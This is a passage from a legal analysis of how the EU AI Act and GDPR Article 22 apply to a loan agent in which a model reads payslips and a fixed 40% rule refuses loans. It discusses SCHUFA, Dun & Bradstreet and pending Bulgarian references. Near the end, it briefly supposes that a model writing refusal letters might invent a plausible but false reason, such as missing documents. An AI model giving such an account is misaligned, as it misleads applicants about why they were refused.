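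One of the European Commission's examples seems to support the opposite conclusion. In some weather forecasting, machine learning estimates quantities such as the behaviour of clouds, and established physics models then use the estimates. The Commission treats the whole system, including the machine learning, as outside the definition. The lender could argue that variant A has the same structure, since a model supplies a number and a conventional rule does the rest. But the comparison is weak, because the Commission excludes the weather system on the ground that machine learning speeds up an established calculation. The payslip reader instead supplies one of the numbers used in the division of €960 by €2,350, and in this case it supplies the wrong number.

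An inference-only reading would treat the payslip reader as the AI system and the 40% rule as ordinary software that receives its output. This is consistent, because the same line of code would have the same status in variants A and C. It also fits the Commission's view that inference is indispensable. But the AI system's output would then be "€2,350", not the refusal. The lender could argue that its AI reads documents and doesn't assess creditworthiness, so the high-risk duties never apply, even though software alone refused the loan. The reading also can't explain why a user interface is part of a system.

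Under another reading, the provider's-boundary reading, the answer depends on what the provider supplies and for what use. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends. The European Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant, which fulfils its purpose partly through integration "into a broader customer service workflow". If an AI system can be integrated into a workflow, the workflow must be larger than the system.

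This matches the way companies buy software. A firm might sell the same payslip reader to landlords, employers and lenders, and holding it responsible for a 40% limit it has never seen would be harsh. The same excuse isn't available to a firm that sells a complete loan agent with the limit built in. A company could try to avoid responsibility by dividing one product into two on paper, much as Clearview tried to separate its algorithm from its database. The Commission's emphasis on architecture and functionality should make this harder. A lender that builds the reader and the rule together, and uses them only to decide on loans, can't change what they do by describing them as two products.

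| Reading | Variant A: the model reads the payslip | Variant C: the applicant types in the income |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The reader and the 40% rule form one AI system | No AI system |
| Inference only | The reader is an AI system and the 40% rule is not part of it | No AI system |
| Provider's boundary | The 40% rule is included if the provider supplies a loan agent, but not if it supplies only a reader | No AI system |

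For a lender that builds variant A itself, the whole-system reading is the most convincing. The provider's boundary matters more when different firms supply the parts. Whichever reading is right, including the rule in the system doesn't determine whether the system is high-risk, because Article 6(3) has exceptions.

Variant C is not an AI system on any reading, because no part of it infers, unless a court were to treat the 40% rule as a small expert system. An applicant who mistypes their income in variant C therefore gets no protection from the AI Act's rules on systems, while an applicant whose payslip the model misreads in variant A may get some. This difference is partly justified, because people can check what they typed but may never see the figure that the model extracted. But that justifies special treatment only for reading errors. If the lender's policy was 45% and a programmer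 typed 40%, applicants in both variants would suffer equally and be equally unable to see why.

### Two questions from Sofia

The Court of Justice could settle some of this when it answers two references for a preliminary ruling from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. In such a reference, a national court that has yet to decide its own case asks the Court of Justice to interpret EU law.

In Case C-806/24, the phone company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer objected to the company's automatic calculation of fees and relied on Article 86(1) of the AI Act. That article gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them is based on the output of a high-risk AI system. This right is separate from the right to an explanation in the GDPR.

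*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists 17 questions from a Sofia court. The court asks whether the customer can find out which algorithm calculates the bills and what data it uses, and whether a judge can demand the source code. It also asks whether companies that run such systems must involve lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards". Several questions have little to do with automation, such as whether compensation for ending a contract early should be based on the promotional price the customer had agreed to or on the higher standard price.

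None of the 17 questions is about whether the billing software is an AI system under Article 3(1). As published in the Official Journal of the European Union, they refer to artificial intelligence and automated decisions as if Article 86 covered both equally. If Yettel's software merely multiplies usage by a tariff and adds the monthly fee, it resembles variant C and is probably basic data processing. For Article 86 to apply, billing phone customers would also have to be a high-risk use. The Court could reject the Article 86 argument on either ground, or because the article was not due to apply until August 2026. It may therefore not need to define the boundary between expert systems and ordinary software.

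The Court does not appear to have ruled yet. In May, Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that both Bulgarian references were still pending and that neither could succeed on Article 86 at that point. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026), which covers selected consumer judgments from July to October, does not mention Yettel.

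The Court of Justice has decided a related case that is easy to confuse with this one. In July 2025 the Sofia court sent it a second set of questions about the same dispute. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Court dismissed them that December as manifestly inadmissible, because the Sofia court had not sufficiently explained why it needed an answer.

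Consumer law may help the customer more. NOVA Consumer Lab reports that on 8 October 2026, in a Romanian dispute about phone contracts, the Court of Justice ruled that national courts can declare disproportionate early-termination fees unfair. That protection does not depend on whether AI calculated the fee.

The other reference, Case C-245/25, arose from a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the ten questions from the Official Journal and lists the case as pending. The Sofia court intends to rely on a report that an expert prepared using software. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), which appears to cover the same case, describes the software as a program that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters.

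This reference bears more directly on the definition. The Sofia court asks whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert write such a report. A simulation that only applies textbook equations for speed and braking distance generates automated outcomes without any AI. If the Court of Justice simply answered yes to the question as written, the term would cover software that recital 12 seems to exclude.

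EU Law Radar thinks the answer is no on a literal reading of the Act, but for another reason. The relevant high-risk category covers AI used by or on behalf of a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and a court's expert is not a judicial authority. EU Law Radar is uneasy with this result, because errors and bias in the software would end up in the judgment whoever ran it. If the Court adopts this reading, it could decide the case without asking whether the accident simulator is AI.

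## Does a fixed final rule take the AI out of the high-risk category?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A lender that admits variant A contains AI can still argue that the AI isn't high-risk, because the model only copies a number from a payslip and the code that applies the fixed 40% rule and refuses the loan isn't AI. If both claims succeed, software can refuse loans with no human involvement and no high-risk duties. Each claim has some support in the Act, but they probably don't succeed together.

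### Credit and public benefits in Annex III

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and policing. Point 5(b) of the annex lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Point 5(a) lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

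The classification depends on the use the provider intends, not on how sophisticated the system is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe evaluating creditworthiness as assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay. An agent that refuses loans because repayments take up too much income makes such an assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and their final wording may differ because the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

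Human involvement makes no difference at this stage. The clerk in variant D doesn't change what the system is for, so if variant A is on the list, variant D is too.

The European Commission excludes lending systems from the high-risk list if they are intended solely for services it considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans. The same payslip reader and 40% rule could therefore be high-risk for a mortgage but not for a holiday loan.

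Annex III also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. In the draft, the European Commission says that a tool that spots forged income statements, for example, stays outside point 5(b) even if its output feeds into a credit assessment. Suppose a model wrongly flags a genuine payslip as forged, and a fixed rule refuses every flagged application. The applicant loses the loan, but the model is not high-risk as long as fraud detection is its main intended use. This is because lawmakers made an exception for fraud detection, not because the final rule is fixed.

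### The four conditions of Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve the result of a completed human activity, such as polishing a text
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
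- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

A system has to meet only one of the conditions to fall outside the high-risk category. According to the European Commission, there is no separate test of how risky the system is, but authorities should read the conditions narrowly and in light of the article's general standard that the system must not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. Under Recital 53, a system meets that standard if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, "whether human or automated".

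A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if its task is otherwise narrow or preparatory.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must document their reasons before releasing the system, register it in an EU database and show the assessment to an authority on request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept these duties, but the database entry no longer has to include a summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. A rejected applicant who found the payslip reader in the database could see which condition the provider relied on, but not the reasoning. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties, it can fine the provider.

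### The double escape in variant A

The provider of variant A needs Article 6(3) to exempt the model because turning a payslip into a number is a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Recital 53 supports this argument, since one of its examples of a narrow procedural task is a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which is what a payslip reader does. The European Commission would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, and a chatbot that tells a case handler a benefits applicant's age, which is a fact on a document much like income.

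However, in both of those examples a case handler must review the information before deciding. The European Commission also exempts a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview with an applicant, if the case handler was present and can check the summary. It exempts the translation of applications without mentioning any check, but only because it does not consider translation decisive for eligibility. None of the draft's examples of exempt systems concerns credit. In variant A, nobody checks the figure against the payslip before the code refuses the loan.

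The clerk in variant D might help the provider claim an exemption, since human review can be evidence that the model's task is minor. But the European Commission says that a provider can't exempt a system simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. Variant D resembles the exempt examples if the clerk checks the income against the payslip, but not if the clerk sees only "40.9%, limit 40%".

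The misread figure materially influences the refusal, because the code would have accepted the loan with a correct reading and nothing else in the process could have changed the result. Recital 53 refers to automated decisions as well as human ones, so the provider can't avoid the material influence test by pointing out that ordinary code made the decision.

The provider could reply that this argument would also count against converting documents into data, which the recital expressly allows. Almost any such conversion could change the result, as a scanner would if it blurred a digit. When the payslip reader works properly, it adds nothing to the information already on the payslip.

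That is a fair objection to treating every possible error as material influence. But errors are still relevant, because the European Commission cites the risk of wrongly judging someone ineligible as a reason for classifying benefits systems as high-risk. It seems more sensible to ask what happens to the output next. Under the draft, an output that informs a human assessment is preparatory only if it is a general input, such as supplementary information. The income in variant A is one of only two numbers that determine the answer, and the code acts on it immediately. The model therefore probably materially influences the refusal, although a court that gave more weight to the recital's example could disagree.

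The European Commission wants to prevent providers from assessing the model and the rule separately. Paragraph 75 of the draft says that "split architectures are assessed as a whole", so that companies can't avoid the high-risk rules through system design. Modules that would be exempt by themselves lose the exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

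Paragraph 75 begins with cases in which "several AI systems" form part of a more complex AI system. Variant A has one AI system and one line of ordinary code, so a provider could argue that the paragraph doesn't apply. Other wording in the draft weakens that argument. Paragraph 75 later refers to "components" and "modules", and paragraph 90 denies the exemption to an AI system that is part of a "complex system", without requiring the other parts to be AI. Taken literally, paragraph 90 denies the exemption to any listed system that is part of an agent.

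Preventing circumvention also seems to require treating a model combined with a fixed rule the same way as two combined models. Otherwise, a provider could escape the duties by replacing its second model with a fixed threshold, even though nothing would change for applicants. Still, the Commission could remove the doubt by writing "AI systems or other software" in the final version.

The draft allows exemptions for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" from a high-risk system and don't feed it outputs that materially influence a case. A tool that files payslips in the right folder could meet this test. The payslip reader can't easily meet it, because the 40% rule can't be applied without its output.

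**Is reading a payslip profiling?** The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which has three conditions. The processing must be automated, use personal data, and aim to evaluate something personal, such as someone's economic situation. Automated payslip reading meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the European Commission says that an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, and copying €2,400 from a page involves none of these.

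Reading the payslip is probably not profiling, but reading it and applying the 40% rule probably is. The rule uses income and repayments to sort applicants into those who can afford the loan and those who can't. The provider might call this simple classification, like sorting people by age, which the draft says isn't necessarily profiling. But the purpose of the classification matters, and here it is to judge whether someone can repay.

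This makes the boundary of the AI system very important:

| | The 40% rule is part of the AI system | The 40% rule is outside the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Reads the payslip and refuses the loan | Reads the payslip |
| Does it profile the applicant? | Probably | Probably not |
| Can Article 6(3) exempt it? | Not if it profiles | Doubtful, because its output determines an automated refusal |

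The whole-system reading fits the definition of an AI system best when the lender builds everything itself. Under that reading, variant A falls in the middle column, and the system stays in the high-risk category even if the rule is not AI by itself. To avoid that category, the lender must show that the rule is outside the AI system, and also that a figure which determines the refusal doesn't materially influence it.

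Buying the reader from another firm may not help the lender much. If the vendor presents the reader as suitable for a wide range of uses and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission will treat credit decisions as part of the reader's intended purpose. If the vendor excludes them and the lender uses the reader for loans anyway, the lender may take over the provider's duties under Article 25, because it has changed the reader's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

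### Variant B and its cut-off

Variant B, in which the model produces a risk score, is much easier to classify as high-risk if the scoring method counts as AI. Establishing a credit score is itself a listed use, and predicting whether someone will default is profiling, so Article 6(3) can't exempt the model. The European Commission also says that a system that assigns a score or ranking to data does more than a narrow procedural task.

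A fixed cut-off doesn't take the model out of the high-risk category, even if a different company applies it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even though the agency passes the scores to others, who decide on loans or housing.

But the Act's duties may not cover the cut-off itself. The agency must meet those duties for its scoring system, which may not contain a cut-off. If the lender writes the cut-off into its own software, it can argue that this code is outside the agency's system. The Act might then not require anyone to test or document the cut-off that turns a score into a refusal, even though the model that produces the score is tested and documented.

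The draft makes similar distinctions for AI that routes or filters material in public services. AI that only suggests which office should handle a benefits application is outside the list of high-risk uses. AI that assesses whether a healthcare application needs an in-depth examination is high-risk, even if a case handler decides whether to forward it. The European Commission would exempt a tool that sorts visa documents into fixed folders, but not if it hides some of them.

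### What the duties require of the code around the model

If variant A is high-risk, its provider must meet requirements for the whole system, including any ordinary code in it. A lender that builds the agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures set in advance. Testing the payslip reader alone would miss the number that matters most to applicants, which is how often the system wrongly refuses a loan. For a misreading that lowers income by a given amount, the probability is roughly

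P(wrong refusal) = P(misreading) × P(applicant is close enough to the limit),

if misreadings are equally common among all applicants. An income of €2,350 instead of €2,400 affects those whose true ratio is above 39.2% and no more than 40%. Suppose the model makes an error of this size on 2% of payslips and 3% of applicants are in that range. Six applicants in 10,000 then lose a loan they should have had. If brokers adjust loans to fit just under the limit, 20% of applicants might be in the range, and the figure rises to 40 in 10,000 although the model has not changed.

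Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. It doesn't list the fields a loan agent must record, but tracing this refusal would require a log of the extracted income, the repayments and the limit in force that day. A log with only the model's messages might not show which limit the code applied.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, this includes being able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to approve every refusal, but the lender can't let the code send refusals that nobody can reverse. Programmers have to build the ability to reverse them into the scaffolding, because the model can't recall a letter.

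Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to internal errors and faults, which should include choosing what happens when a check crashes or times out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of whether an agent performs its tasks reliably, although they think robustness comes closest. Variant A is easier to measure than most agents because each application has a correct answer under the lender's policy.

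Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is being used in their case. If the lender controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

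The articles apply these duties to the system as a whole, so an error counts against its accuracy whether it came from the model or from a fixed limit. The lender might object that the duties were never meant to cover a badly chosen limit. The European Union's amending regulation describes the high-risk requirements as addressing risks inherent to AI systems, such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour and poor accuracy, and a programmer who types 40% instead of 45% creates no risk specific to models.

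### Limits on the model as a safety requirement

In some cases, providers meet the requirements through fixed code. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers should use controls outside the generative model to limit an agent's privileges (the tools and data it can use). They base this on the Act's cybersecurity requirement, and think that a technical standard applying it to systems with tools must address privileges in the architecture.

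A model may ignore a refund limit written in its prompt, but a gateway outside the model enforces the limit whatever the model requests. If the provider relies on such a gateway to show that its agent is secure, it can hardly claim that the gateway is unrelated to the AI system. It could still call the gateway part of the agent's operating environment, but it would then have to tell deployers that the agent is safe only in that environment.

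Nannini and colleagues also think providers should start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, instead of trying to classify its architecture. For variant A, the list would include the refusal and the applicant, whether a model or a line of code issued the refusal. The list wouldn't settle the legal boundary, but it would make the 40% rule hard to overlook.

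### Changing the limit from 40% to 35%

Suppose that a year after launch, the lender lowers the limit to 35%. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Second, it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

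Changing the limit doesn't alter the purpose, which is still to decide on loans. If the provider tested and documented limits from 35% to 45%, it also planned for the change. The answer is less clear if it tested only 40%, because a limit of 35% could leave many more applicants close to the cut-off. The same reading errors would then cause more wrong refusals, and the tested accuracy would no longer hold, though a small change in the error rate might not affect compliance. Most changes to the limit are therefore probably not substantial modifications, but an untested one could be.

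Removing the clerk from variant D is a stronger candidate. The code change would be small, but the provider may have relied on the clerk to satisfy Article 14.

If the lender bought the agent, a substantial modification would also make the lender its provider under Article 25. This applies only if the limit is part of the high-risk system. If the limit is separate code, the lender can change it freely. Under the rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, a new limit doesn't count as a modification because it involves no training.

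Nannini and colleagues are more concerned about agents whose behaviour changes while they run, without anyone editing the code. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such changes. A fixed rule changes only when someone edits it, and those edits are easy to record, but the model that supplies its inputs can still change.

### The postponed dates

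The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product-safety law, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

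If a private lender puts variant A into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the lender significantly changes its design on or after that date. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they make no such change.

Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the boundary of the system matters here too. A lender that treats the 40% rule as part of its AI system must consider whether each new limit ends the exemption, while one that treats the rule as separate code could rewrite its lending policy every month and still claim that the system had not changed since 2027. That claim would be harder to make after replacing the model, which the lender may eventually have to do if the supplier withdraws the old one.

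## When is a computed result an automated decision?

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so the lender already has to comply with it and can't wait until December 2027. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It doesn't mention AI, so the lender can't avoid the restriction by proving that its 40% rule is ordinary software or is separate from the model that reads the payslip.

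### Three conditions and no mention of AI

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case. It sets out three conditions, all of which must be met:

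- there is a decision
- the decision is based solely on automated processing
- it has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a legal effect as a change to someone's rights or contractual status, as when an authority denies them a welfare payment. Which other effects are similarly significant is less clear, but recital 71 of the GDPR gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. The refusal in variant A is almost identical to this example. Rijo also links Uber's €825 million fine in 2026 to this GDPR article.

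The GDPR defines processing as almost any operation on personal data. A program that divides €960 by €2,350 is carrying out automated processing, and so is a language model that reads a payslip. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated "where it is carried out without human intervention", whatever the technology. Legal limits on automated decisions also long predate today's AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing, and an EU directive extended the principle beyond courts in 1995. Many of the programs lawmakers could have had in mind then were sets of hand-written rules.

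Article 22 seems to cover more than decisions that evaluate a person, because the words "including profiling" imply that profiling is only one kind of automated processing. A lender might argue for a narrower reading, because recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects". The Court didn't have to settle this in SCHUFA, because credit scoring is plainly profiling. The answer also matters little for the 40% rule, which is probably profiling too because it is used to assess whether someone can afford a loan. It could matter for a rule that only checks whether a form arrived before a deadline.

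### A prohibition or a right to object

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions or merely lets people object to them. If Article 22 gave only a right to object, the lender could refuse loans through variant A until an applicant complained, and many applicants wouldn't know they had grounds to complain. Under a prohibition, the lender needs a legal exception before it refuses the first loan, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint.

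The Article 29 Working Party, the group of data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), read the article as a prohibition in its 2017 guidelines. CIPL (2017), a privacy think tank, replied that the text didn't require a prohibition and that people could be protected effectively without one. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, agreed with CIPL about the text. Jisc's response to the draft guidelines, *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017), warned that a ban would deter useful new technology and encourage organisations to overuse consent.

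In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice sided with the Working Party in a single paragraph, holding that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle", which people don't have to invoke individually. The word "right" in Article 22(1) supports the critics. But the exceptions in Article 22(2) include explicit consent, and there would be little need for that exception if companies could go ahead until someone objected.

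### When the lender may refuse automatically

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

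The lender would probably rely on the contract exception. It could argue that it can't offer instant online loans to thousands of people without automation. The argument would be weaker for a lender that already employs clerks to examine every application and only wants to save their wages.

Article 22(4) is stricter about decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership. These require explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law, as well as suitable safeguards. Some payslips show church tax or union dues, so this can matter for them. In variant A, the model receives the whole payslip but the rule uses only income and repayments, so the refusal isn't based on the applicant's religion. That would be harder to say of variant B if its risk model used everything on the page as input.

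Article 22 therefore doesn't necessarily stop the lender from using variant A. But the applicant must be able to reach a person who can open the payslip, see €2,400 and change the result.

### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It calculates a score by placing a person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group has. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent negative information about her to a third party. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted the parts she considered wrong erased.

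SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

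The Court of Justice first considered the word "decision", which the GDPR doesn't define. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay. The Court easily found that the processing was solely automated, because the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as calculated automatically in its question.

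To assess the effects on OQ, the Court looked at what banks did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant, even though a bank sent the refusal. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

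According to a 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law, nobody disputed that the scores were automatic or that a refusal of credit was the kind of decision Article 22 covers. It was less clear whether a score counted as a decision, and on that point the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks used it. An agency therefore can't tell from its own software whether it is making decisions. The same score could be a decision if it goes to a bank that refuses everyone below 600 points, but not if it goes to a landlord who barely looks at it.

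The Court of Justice also had a practical reason for its broad interpretation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its method to OQ, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to explain the method, but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

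SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful in these circumstances unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

### When the last step is a fixed rule

SCHUFA concerned an assessment made early in the process. The Court did not have to consider the reverse arrangement, in which a model supplies only a fact and a fixed rule then determines the refusal. The lender in variant A might try to use the judgment in its favour by arguing that the important automated step was the model's reading and that the 40% rule merely carried out what followed.

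That argument should fail, because the judgment extends Article 22 to an earlier step without excluding the final one. Recital 71 still gives automatic refusal of credit as an example of a decision, and the 40% rule is the step that turns two numbers into a refusal. The refusal also didn't follow from the payslip alone, because the lender chose the limit.

It is less clear whether the figure of €2,350 is also a decision. The answer matters little if the lender runs the payslip reader itself, because the lender is responsible for the refusal either way. It matters more if an outside firm reads payslips for many lenders and sends back only the income. The figure has a determining role, as the score did in SCHUFA, because the code refuses the loan whenever the figure is too low.

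Even so, the firm is probably not making a decision. The Court's ruling concerned an assessment of a person's ability to pay, and copying an income from a payslip involves no assessment. If producing any figure that determined a later result were a decision, the applicant's employer would be deciding on the loan whenever its payroll software printed the payslip. The gap in legal protection is also smaller. A bank can't explain a SCHUFA score it receives, but the lender can use the payslip, the extracted income and the limit to explain the refusal and find the mistake.

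In variant B, the refusal is again an automated decision by the lender. If a credit agency supplies the score, calculating it is probably a second automated decision, because the lender draws strongly on the score when it refuses everyone whose score misses a cut-off. The AI Act's duties for the agency's scoring system may not cover a cut-off that the lender wrote, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers the resulting refusal.

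Variant C probably contains no AI system, but the refusal is still an automated decision with a significant effect, so the applicant has the same rights under Article 22 as in variant A.

| Variant | Is the refusal an automated decision? | Is the output before it also one? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the model reads the payslip | Yes | Probably not, because the income is a fact and not an assessment |
| B: the model produces a risk score | Yes | Probably, if a separate agency supplies the score |
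| C: the applicant types in the income | Yes | There is no earlier output |

These answers assume that no human meaningfully takes part. In variant D, the result depends on what the clerk actually does.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The right to contest a refusal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR therefore require companies that make automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in a case about a very small contract.

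*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found that she couldn't afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency went to court, arguing that this would reveal a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

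CK still didn't get an explanation. The city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already said enough, so she went to another court. The agency's information also appeared to be wrong. The score it had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the agency had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check this information.

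The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The company must explain this concisely and in plain language, even if its system is complicated.

Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people would understand neither. The Court suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is often called a counterfactual explanation.

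If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

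The Court didn't examine whether being refused a €10 phone contract was significant enough for Article 22. The Vienna court that referred the questions had assumed that the article applied, so the case is only weak evidence that Article 22 always covers such small refusals. CIPL had argued in 2017 that it should cover only decisions with a serious impact.

### Explaining a model and a rule together

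In variant A, the lender could write that it refused the loan because repayments exceeded 40% of income. This describes the rule correctly, but it would confuse an applicant who knows that €960 is exactly 40% of €2,400. The lender could also write that an AI model had analysed the payslip, which would be true but wouldn't help the applicant.

The explanation has to include the number the model passed to the rule. A sufficient explanation might read: "Our software read your monthly income as €2,350. Your repayments are €960, which is 40.9% of that. Our limit is 40%, so we would have accepted an income of €2,400." The applicant could see the mistake immediately and contest the figure without knowing how the model misread a 4 as a 3, so the explanation doesn't need to cover that.

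The extracted income is also personal data, so the applicant can ask for it under the general right of access in Article 15 and have it corrected under Article 16. But the lender can only supply the figure if the scaffolding stored it. Having the model read the payslip again isn't a safe substitute, because it might correctly read a figure it got wrong the first time.

Letting the model write the explanation by itself is also risky. If the affordability check gives it only the word "refused", the model may produce a plausible but false reason, such as missing documents. The Court requires companies to explain what they actually did. In CK's case, the Court held that the agency had to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result it had sent her. The reasons should therefore come from the code that applied the rule, although a model could put them into plain language.

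Variant C needs a shorter explanation, but the limit matters there too. If a programmer typed the wrong limit, an applicant told only that the loan was "unaffordable" can't discover the error. Knowing that the limit was 40% would let the applicant compare it with the lender's published policy, if there is one. The lender may regard the limit as a trade secret, perhaps because brokers would adjust applications to fit it, but it would then have to make that argument to the authority or the court.

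Variant B is harder, because a counterfactual depends on both the model and the cut-off. Suppose an agency estimates the probability of default p by logistic regression, and the lender refuses anyone with a probability above 5%. The agency's formula first adds up the weighted facts about the applicant to give a total z, where

z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An applicant with p = 6% has z ≈ −2.75, and the 5% cut-off corresponds to z ≈ −2.94, so the applicant would have needed to lower z by about 0.19 to get the loan. If each extra year in the same job lowers z by 0.1, two more years would have been enough.

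That sentence about two years is the kind of information the Court had in mind, but neither company can produce it alone. The agency knows the weight of 0.1 but may not know the 5% cut-off, while the lender knows the cut-off but not the weight. In SCHUFA, the Court was concerned that the bank couldn't explain the agency's score. The agency may also be unable to explain the lender's cut-off, so a useful explanation may require the two companies to exchange information or each explain its own part.

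### People whom early sorting removes

Many processes have more stages than the lender's, some automated and some not. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified five complications in applying Article 22 to such processes. The later SCHUFA judgment resolves only some of these problems.

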